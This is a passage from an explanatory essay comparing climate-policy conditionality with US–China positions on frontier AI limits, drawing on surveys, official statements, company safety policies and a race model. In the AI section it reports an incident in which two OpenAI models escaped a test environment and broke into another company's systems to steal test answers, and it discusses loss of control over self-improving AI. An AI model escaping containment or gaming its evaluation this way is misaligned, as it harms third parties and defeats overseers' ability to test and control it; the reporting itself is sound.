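Aklin and Mildenberger were not persuaded, and replied with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They have a point, because a theory that fits both action and inaction has to be tested on some other prediction. If free riding drives policy, countries with more people should be willing to pay more to avoid each tonne of emissions, because they suffer more of the total harm. In the example, a country that gained $50 from each tonne cut would make cuts costing up to $50 a tonne. Carbon prices in 2020 did not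 follow this pattern, even after allowing for other differences between countries. This counts against free riding as the main cause of weak policy, though a carbon price is only one kind of policy.

Kennard and Schnakenberg's defence also doesn't support a politician who claims to be waiting for China, because Chinese cuts in the example give the United States no new reason to cut. To be sincerely waiting, a country would have to care about something else, such as factories that might move abroad or the unfairness of paying for cuts when others don't.

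### Do voters want to wait?

If voters think going first is unfair, governments might have to wait even when waiting brings no advantage. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, used polls from 26 countries to measure how common this view was. In 2009, pollsters asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their side should do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% wanted their side to do as much as possible, and in the United States 76% did.

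Before the Copenhagen conference, pollsters for the World Bank asked people in 16 countries whether their country should commit to limiting its emissions if other countries reached an agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to take steps if they did not. The table combines the answers for four countries and gives the average for all 16.

| | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Act only if others don't | Never act |
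|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| India | 83% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| United States | 73% | 12% | 3% | 13% |
| Russia | 67% | 19% | 2% | 13% |
| All 16 countries | 86% | 8% | 3% | 4% |

Agreeing that one's country has a responsibility to "take steps" is easy, because the phrase could mean almost anything. But Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected energy prices to rise were at least as willing as those who didn't to act regardless of what other countries did.

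Surveys that named China and India gave similar results. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, an average of 80% of people with an opinion wanted to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did. Just 9% wanted to cut them only if both industrial and developing countries did too, which was roughly the position 95 senators voted for in 1997.

Tingley and Tomz also recruited 708 American adults online and asked what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large cut. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average score rose from 53 if other countries changed nothing to 64 if they made small cuts and just over 70 if they made large ones, but it did not fall if they used more fossil fuels. The sample leaned towards the Democrats, and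 everyone answered all five questions in one sitting, which may have led some people to try to look consistent.

Later experiments tested whether information about other countries changed people's minds. Takemura's *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action* describes a survey by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer of about 1,200 people each in the United States and India. Most respondents didn't care whether a policy depended on what other countries did. The researchers then gave some respondents reasons to doubt that acting alone would work, for example that the United States produces only a fifth of the world's carbon emissions. Support for acting alone fell from 72% to 60% in the United States and from 60% to 58% in India.

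Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. They told most of them how coal use had changed in their own country, and told some of these people how it had changed elsewhere too. Everyone then chose five times between two possible climate agreements. News that Britain was burning more coal lowered the chance that people would support the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but that chance stayed above 75%. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to any news from abroad, while Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became keener to include China in the agreement.

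This was a fairly mild test of how people react to broken promises. The information was about coal, which people may want to cut for cleaner air, and nobody was told that a country had missed its Paris pledge. A choice between two agreements is also a better measure of which one people prefer than of whether they would rather have neither. In a second study of the same two countries, *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer found that other countries' cuts raised support for action at home. Increases abroad lowered support only sometimes, depending on which country was responsible and what the respondents' own country had done.

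Two other studies found stronger effects. In *Improving Public Support for Climate Action Through Multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2021) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. 53% approved if their country acted alone, and 60% if other major economies also acted. The difference almost vanished when the researchers also told people that the tax would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change. People seem to care whether other countries act partly because they expect it to make the policy work. But the cost to their own household probably mattered more. When people in these countries and the United States compared packages of policies, raising the monthly cost from about $53 to $213 for an American household, or by a similar amount in Europe, lowered support by 17 points.

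The clearest contrary result comes from *Climate Change Policy Preferences and Foreign State Behavior*, a survey experiment with 3,464 people in Switzerland. When respondents were told that important emitters had missed their targets, support fell sharply, both for stronger Swiss targets and for meeting the existing ones. The drop was largest among people who already disliked climate policy or expected it to cost them or the country a lot. Switzerland is a small country whose cuts barely affect the climate, so its citizens may have more reason than Americans or Chinese to see acting alone as pointless.

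Most voters in these studies did not want to wait for other countries, but the minority who did was big enough to decide a close vote. Steffen Kallbekken, a Norwegian climate researcher, told Takemura that industry's support matters to governments too. A company that competes with Chinese firms may care very much what China does, even if most of its customers don't.

### Four decisions

Fear of going first explains the wording of the 1997 Senate resolution and the position of Robert Byrd, who wanted a treaty if it bound China. It does not explain the votes of senators who rejected binding limits outright. Conflict at home explains those votes, and also why the Senate was so much more insistent about China than the public seems to have been. Unions and manufacturers worried about competition, and coal states worried about coal. But these industries' worries were partly about China, so we can't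 fully separate the two explanations using this vote.

Fear of going first doesn't explain nearly as well why Europe ratified Kyoto in 2002, a year after the United States pulled out. Domestic conflict explains it better, since environmental voters were influential and Green parties sat in several governments, including Germany's. But it explains less well why the EU then made trade concessions to get Russia to ratify, because a government that cared only about its voters could have cut emissions without a treaty in force. Free riding is consistent with Kyoto's modest results, but it doesn't explain why the EU bargained so hard for a treaty either.

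Conflict at home easily explains why Barack Obama offered no more in 2009 than the House of Representatives had approved, and why the climate bill behind his offer failed in the Senate even after China had announced its own target. It less easily explains why Obama spent so much of the last day at Copenhagen on outside checks of China's emissions. Fear of going first would explain that, but so would his need to answer opponents who said that China would cheat.

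In 2014 Xi Jinping promised, in a joint announcement with Obama, that China's emissions would peak, as one would expect if each country was reluctant to move alone. In September 2025 he promised China's first absolute cut in emissions while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement. Fear of going first doesn't easily explain that, at least if the United States was the country China was waiting for. But China did have the EU as a partner. According to USC Dornsife, the two had jointly promised on 24 July 2025 to strengthen their targets.

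China's domestic interests had also changed. It had become the largest maker of solar panels and batteries, so more of its companies gained when the world burned less coal. A country that was simply free riding might also have promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10% over a decade, because that may be little more than China would cut for its own benefit. Outsiders can see much less of the contest between Chinese ministries and industries than of a debate in the US Senate, so the domestic explanation is harder to check for China.

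Conflict at home explains the four decisions better than fear of going first does, though neither is enough by itself. Governments do seem to influence each other somewhat. They were more likely to strengthen their pledges by the 2021 Glasgow conference if the countries they worked with in many international organisations had set strong targets in 2015. This could be because friendly countries encourage each other, or because they are similar to begin with.

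### How a rival's freedom becomes an argument at home

The two explanations combine when opponents of a limit need to persuade people who have no strong interest in it. A coal company would lose from a limit even if China accepted one too. A senator from a state without coal is unlikely to oppose the limit to protect the company's profits, but might oppose it if the company argues that China will take jobs from the senator's state.

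Suppose 50 of 100 senators would vote for a limit whatever China did, 15 would vote for it only if China accepted a limit too, and 35 would never vote for one. A bill that needs 60 votes passes with 65 if China accepts and fails with 50 if it doesn't. A treaty that needs 67 votes fails either way. China's refusal is then the real obstacle to the bill but makes no difference to the treaty, even if senators give the same speeches about both.

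The 35 opponents have good reason to keep the other 15 thinking about China. *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025) reviews research on how beliefs about other people's behaviour affect willingness to cooperate. If people help when they think others are helping, an opponent can lower support by convincing them that others aren't. The 12-point drop that Bernauer and Gampfer reported in the United States gives some idea of how well a similar argument can work.

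Voters can also learn from what other countries do. *Informational Spillovers and Climate Policy Appropriateness* (Melnick, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which anti-climate groups try to shape what voters learn about the risks, but voters also see which policies foreign governments adopt. A country that goes first may therefore weaken such groups in another country by giving voters there a reason to doubt them.

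Political leaders can create opposition as well as respond to it. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) reports experiments that Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate ran in the United States and Argentina around Donald Trump's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. When they contacted some of their American respondents again after he announced the withdrawal in January 2025, support for the agreement among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. In Argentina, news of the American exit slightly weakened concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement. People seem to have been influenced more by their own leaders than by a foreign government's decision.

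### Telling a pretext from a condition

The most direct test of whether a politician was sincerely waiting for another country is whether they support a limit once that country meets their condition. If the condition was a pretext, they will find another objection. For the test to work, the politician has to state the condition in advance, and someone else has to judge whether the other country has met it. Otherwise, a politician who says "China must do its part" can keep raising the requirement each time China acts.

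Legislators could also pass a law that takes effect only when the other country adopts a specified limit. Someone who is really waiting for China has little reason to vote against it, since the law has no effect until China acts. A vote in favour is less informative than a vote against. Suppose a senator would lose 10 if the limit took effect but sees a 2% chance that China will meet the condition. The expected loss from voting yes is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which the benefit of looking cooperative could easily outweigh. If the chance were 50%, the expected loss would be 5, and a yes vote would be much stronger evidence that the senator would accept the limit. In 1997 almost nobody expected China to accept a limit, so senators who opposed any limit could safely vote for the Byrd–Hagel Resolution.

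Without such a law, it helps to look at what else the politician supports. Someone who wants China to accept a limit should favour ways of getting it to accept. Byrd was open to one of these, emissions trading, but Chuck Hagel ruled it out. Opposing limits that have little to do with foreign competition, as George W. Bush did for power plants, also suggests that the politician has some other objection. Neither sign is conclusive, since a person can sincerely want China to join and also think a particular policy costs too much.

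In 2025 China pledged an absolute cut in emissions, which met part of the old American demand, and the United States left the Paris Agreement anyway. This suggests that the Trump administration was not waiting for China, but it is weak evidence about the senators of 1997, because they had asked for a legal commitment and China's pledge is voluntary.

The same test applies to China, which said that rich countries had to deliver first. Most rich countries with Kyoto targets met them, at least officially, and China still refused a binding limit. But the United States, the largest of them, never accepted its target, so China could fairly say that its condition was still unmet. China's demand would have looked much more like a pretext if the United States had cut its emissions as much as it agreed to at Kyoto and paid its share of the promised aid, and China had still refused a binding limit.

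## Are the United States and China refusing AI limits until the other accepts them?

As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly named a limit on AI that it would accept if the other did too. In the climate talks, both governments said what they were waiting for. Some American AI developers have come much closer to making such an offer on AI.

The argument is about frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are somewhat behind. These companies increasingly use AI to build new models. Many researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which models design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

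An incident in July 2026 made the worry more concrete. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies.

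A government or company can refuse any limit, accept one only if its rival does, or accept one regardless of what its rival does. A government may also treat limits differently depending on what they cover, for example by refusing to slow the development of new models but still restricting how people use them.

### What the two governments said in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the United States and China agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also wanted a coordinated slowdown. He suggested that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The two presidents were due to meet in Washington on 24 September.

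Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei proposed it. He wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added "Whoever wins AI, wins!" *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) also describes a phone call that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put on loudspeaker for an audience. Trump told them something to the effect that nothing Amodei had said "will stop our progress". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

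In these statements, Trump never mentioned a Chinese concession that would change his mind. If whoever wins AI wins everything, a president who thinks his country is ahead has reason to refuse a limit even if China accepts it.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was equally dismissive on 14 September, calling the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global rules for AI. Many people in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead, since the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi would follow his own agenda and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

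Xi was milder at the White House, where he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. But a government could agree with that statement and still build new models as fast as it can. Xi did not name any limit, or say what American action would lead him to accept one.

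That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted this with Xi's more cooperative tone. Trump's description of China's position was probably about right on the pace of development, but less accurate on rules in general. In July China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA, thought that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two governments had not even agreed on which models to test or how.

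The Trump administration had also done more than Trump's posts suggested. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both entirely for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration imposed these restrictions without asking China for anything in return, but they limited who could use finished models and left the companies free to build better ones.

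On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was voluntary, but the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

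### What they have agreed

At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel a few days earlier, for incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called that week's talks the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, though their officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024.

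The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it artificial intelligence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, during a summit of Pacific countries on 18 and 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced an understanding about weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two different ways: that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that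 AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

The difference matters because an army makes thousands of minor decisions for every major one. It is also unclear what "involved" means. An officer who spends an hour checking a target is involved, and so is one who approves a hundred targets in a minute. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

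The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two governments have come to accepting a limit together. They probably gave up little, since neither had announced plans to let AI launch a major attack by itself. Bessent stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

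In September and November, the two governments promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in some military decisions. They did not agree to limit how capable a model may become, how much computing power a company may use to train it, or when the company may release it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Florida.

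### Would a limit help China or the United States?

American opponents of a treaty argue that China would sign it and cheat. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that American courts would enforce the rules against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore them. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

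To support the charge of cheating, they cite China's record with trade agreements and draw comparisons with Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. This is a good reason to insist on checks, but it is weak evidence of how China would behave under a treaty whose checks could detect cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg think such a treaty is almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and inspectors would see no difference. They also doubt that anyone could inspect or cap the computing time, models, engineers and electricity that go into AI. (According to their footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of their article.) But the United States already decides which Nvidia chips China may buy, so governments can track at least some of what AI requires, though imperfectly. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies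 exploit loopholes in the controls.

If a Chinese signature is worthless and nobody can check compliance, no Chinese offer would be good enough. Anyone who fully accepts this argument is therefore not waiting for China to go first or to move at the same time, because a conditional position requires believing that the other side could meet the condition.

The Chinese suspicion points the other way, that a slowdown would protect the American lead. Each side's argument can be right, depending on whether China keeps to the deal. Suppose American companies are six months ahead:

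- If both countries stop, the Americans stay six months ahead for as long as the halt lasts.
- If both work at half speed, China needs twelve months to reach the level the Americans have already reached.
- If the Americans stop and China secretly continues, China draws level in six months.

A freeze on AI development that both countries obeyed would preserve the American lead, while one that was broken could let China catch up. Reliable checks would ease American worries about cheating but not Chinese worries about staying behind. China would need something else in return for agreeing, and looser controls on chips were among Xi's main requests in September.

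Neither government has publicly offered to limit AI in exchange for concessions from the other. Trump did not offer to restrain American companies if China restrained its own, and Xi did not offer to slow down if Trump relaxed the chip controls. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but find it very difficult to act together because they value AI for competition.

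### The companies' conditions

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

Anthropic made the same argument at greater length on 4 June, in a report called *When AI Builds Itself*. It thought more time to deal with self-improving AI would probably be good. But a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

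That position is conditional, but the condition is vague because Anthropic did not name the laboratories or say who would judge whether they had stopped. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, pointed out that the company never mentioned China when discussing how to manage self-improving AI, although a worldwide pause is impossible without China.

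OpenAI's condition works in the opposite direction. Since April 2025, its safety policy has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind likewise warned in February 2025 that its use of its safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

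The result of inaction matters here, as it did with the Kyoto and Montreal protocols. If nobody acts, OpenAI's safeguards would stay in place, whereas development would continue under Anthropic's condition for a pause. But a single reckless competitor could give OpenAI a reason to weaken its safeguards.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of the leading American AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories partly conceded that no company or country would slow down by itself.

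Critics quickly asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the chief executives who signed, "It is their company. They could just stop." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the whole approach, saying on the day his chief scientist signed that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

Amodei went somewhat further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei set out three steps:

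1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

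Only the first step is unilateral. It slows nothing down, but it would make a later promise to slow down easier to believe. The second may break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. American companies willing to slow down together therefore depend on the president, who has said he doesn't want them to slow down.

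### What the companies did alone

Both companies talk about conditions, but they also say they have slowed down on their own. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again. These statements weaken the claim that competition leaves companies no choice.

Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to work on its alignment (getting it to behave as intended). He said the company would also try a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than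 a few months apart.

He has a point, because a six-week delay would use up about half of a company's three-month lead. Anthropic reported in June that the length of the tasks its models can complete alone was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a company six weeks behind has models that can complete tasks about a fifth shorter. The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. By Goldstein's count, new models come out about every four months, so the wait takes up about a ninth of the time between them.

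In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, and in the autumn it delayed a model alone. The two are consistent, because a promise binds a company in advance, while the company can decide each time whether to delay. Rivals and governments can therefore rely much less on such delays than on a promise. Anthropic also opposes stopping altogether, which Amodei called "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

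### Are the offers self-serving?

Many critics think Anthropic's warnings about AI serve its own interests. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's September essay "self-serving editorializing", published just as Chinese models were catching up with American ones. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" months before he called for a coordinated slowdown himself.

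The most detailed version of the charge is in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June, days after investors had valued it at $965 billion. It published its report on a pause on 4 June and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A reputation for safety could raise the share price, and the report's figures on how much code Claude writes could also impress investors. Fudan's analysis adds that Anthropic was vague about its willingness to take part in a pause and offered nothing more.

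The timing is suggestive, but it can't establish a motive. If a company expected to go public in 2026, almost any warning it gave that year would have been awkwardly timed. A leading company may also want a slowdown both because it fears the technology and because a slowdown would protect its position. Other critics, such as the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, think Anthropic exaggerates how close self-improving AI is. If they are right, the limits are unnecessary even if the offer is sincere.

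A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its publication dates. The six-week delay set Anthropic back against its closest rivals. Earlier in the year it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it did not require anyone else to accept those restrictions first. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic estimated that the dispute would cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

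Amodei wants China to agree to slow down, but he also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, and easing those is one of the main things it could offer in return. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese companies back, and that the Chinese government would use frontier AI to strengthen its repression and its army. Those may be good reasons to keep the controls, but keeping them makes it harder to meet Anthropic's condition for slowing down. Chuck Hagel created a similar problem when he demanded limits on China while opposing emissions trading.

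### Who already has binding rules?

China regulated chatbots before the United States or the EU did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep forbidden political content out of its answers. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. These rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train as powerful a model as its chips allow.

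The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and took effect in stages. It covers any company that sells in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the largest general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide sales.

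European governments did not make any of this depend on what the United States or China did. But they have postponed other parts of the law. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as machinery and toys have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late and partly for fear that European companies would fall further behind foreign competitors.

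The US Congress has not passed a law that limits frontier AI, and the states have acted first. California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will have similar rules from January 2027.

None of these laws caps how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one. The table therefore separates limits on the pace of development from limits on how people release and use models.

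| | Pace of development | Release and use |
|---|---|---|
| US government | No limits | Some limits whatever China does; joint understanding on major military decisions |
| Chinese government | No limits | Strict limits at home whatever others do; same military understanding |
| EU | No limits | Limits whatever others do, some postponed |
| Anthropic | Long slowdown only if rivals join; short delays alone | Some limits whatever others do |
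| OpenAI | Coordinated slowdown; says it has also slowed alone | Limits, which it may relax if a rival is reckless |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Opposes tight control | Accepts voluntary audits |

Trump has rejected limits on the pace of AI development without naming any condition for accepting them. China's position is harder to establish, because its officials have said less and have attacked the American proposals more than the idea of control. Either government might be more flexible in private. Barack Obama and Xi negotiated quietly for months before they announced their climate targets together in 2014, and Bessent was already proposing an incident channel the week Trump told the UN he rejected global control of AI.

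## Where does the climate comparison hold for AI, and where does it fail?

American officials treat China's progress in AI as a reason not to slow down, much as the Senate once treated China's emissions. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But the stakes differ, because a country could lose far more by holding back on AI than by cutting emissions, and it could also lose far more by failing to hold back.

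### The two problems side by side

Kyoto cost the EU less than 0.1% of GDP, and even the most pessimistic senators in 1997 were worried about jobs and factories. The feared loss in AI is much larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread belief that the first country to build AI that matches human abilities across the board could dominate the world. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because nobody could test the plan and the defender could use decoys. If he is right, a country that falls behind might lose a lot of money and influence, but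 a rival still couldn't safely invade it.

A reckless country also harms itself more with AI than with emissions. Most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on others, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, would threaten its developer as much as its rivals if it escaped control. A government that avoids such an accident protects all its citizens, so it has a selfish reason for restraint that climate policy mostly lacks. But the government must first believe in the danger, and many US senators in 1997 did not believe in global warming.

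Fewer parties matter in AI than in climate, at least for now. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so those two governments could achieve a lot by themselves. If both stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years, and many more people could do it.

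In the climate talks, poorer countries asked for room to grow. The United States could accept a richer India, whereas in AI the leading country mainly fears that the other side will catch up. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts it at about seven. The ten years' grace that developing countries got under the Montreal Protocol is about 17 times as long as a seven-month lead.

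China has nevertheless asked the United States to move first in one respect. Shortly before the September talks, its state broadcaster published two principles that many observers took to be the government's terms: the United States should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules worked on its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, because Washington had restricted releases by American companies and not by Chinese ones. That assessment seems generous, since China also asked for published rules and outside audits, and the administration was keeping its rules secret.

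Compliance is harder to check for AI than for climate policy, where inspectors can estimate a country's CO2 from the fuel it burns. In the same collection as Fearon, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a rival's economic and military secrets. Large groups of chips are easier to find. Scher and colleagues note that a site with more than 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, shows up on satellite images through its size, heat and power supply. But they also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed their proposed training limit in 12 days, potentially before anyone notices. Kyoto's final accounts, by comparison, came out three years after its compliance period ended.

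Governments also have much less time to agree on AI. They took 18 years to get from Kyoto to Paris, and AI talks that began today and took as long would end in 2044. Some forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research between 2028 and 2033. A late climate treaty is still useful, because each tonne of emissions avoided means slightly less warming, but an AI treaty signed after someone has lost control of a superintelligence might be no use at all.

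### When does self-interest favour a pause?

Researchers disagree about which game the two countries are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon model it as a prisoner's dilemma, the less hopeful of the two games from the climate debate, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding the risks of misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel and colleagues show how the answer depends on the numbers used.

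Their model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once, either to race towards ASI or to pause and put safety first. There are three possible results:

- A country that wins safely gets 1.
- A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- If the winner loses control of its ASI, both countries get −*C*, where *C* is the cost of the catastrophe compared with the value of winning.

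A country that wins after pausing never loses control, while one that wins after racing loses control 15% of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing makes a country more likely to win, by an amount that depends on who is ahead and how uncertain the technology is.

Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the formulas give it an 82% chance. It gains 32 percentage points, but it also creates a 12% chance of catastrophe (0.82 × 0.15). In a catastrophe it loses both the prize it would have won and the further cost *C*, a total of 1 + *C*. Racing against a rival that has paused therefore pays only if

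0.32 × *W* > 0.12 × (1 + *C*).

With the unrounded figures and *W* = 1, this holds when *C* is below about 1.6. If a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, a country does better by pausing when its rival pauses. The table shows one country's average result for three values of *C*, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
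| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused. At *C* = 4 they are in an assurance game, and a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 31% likely to pause.

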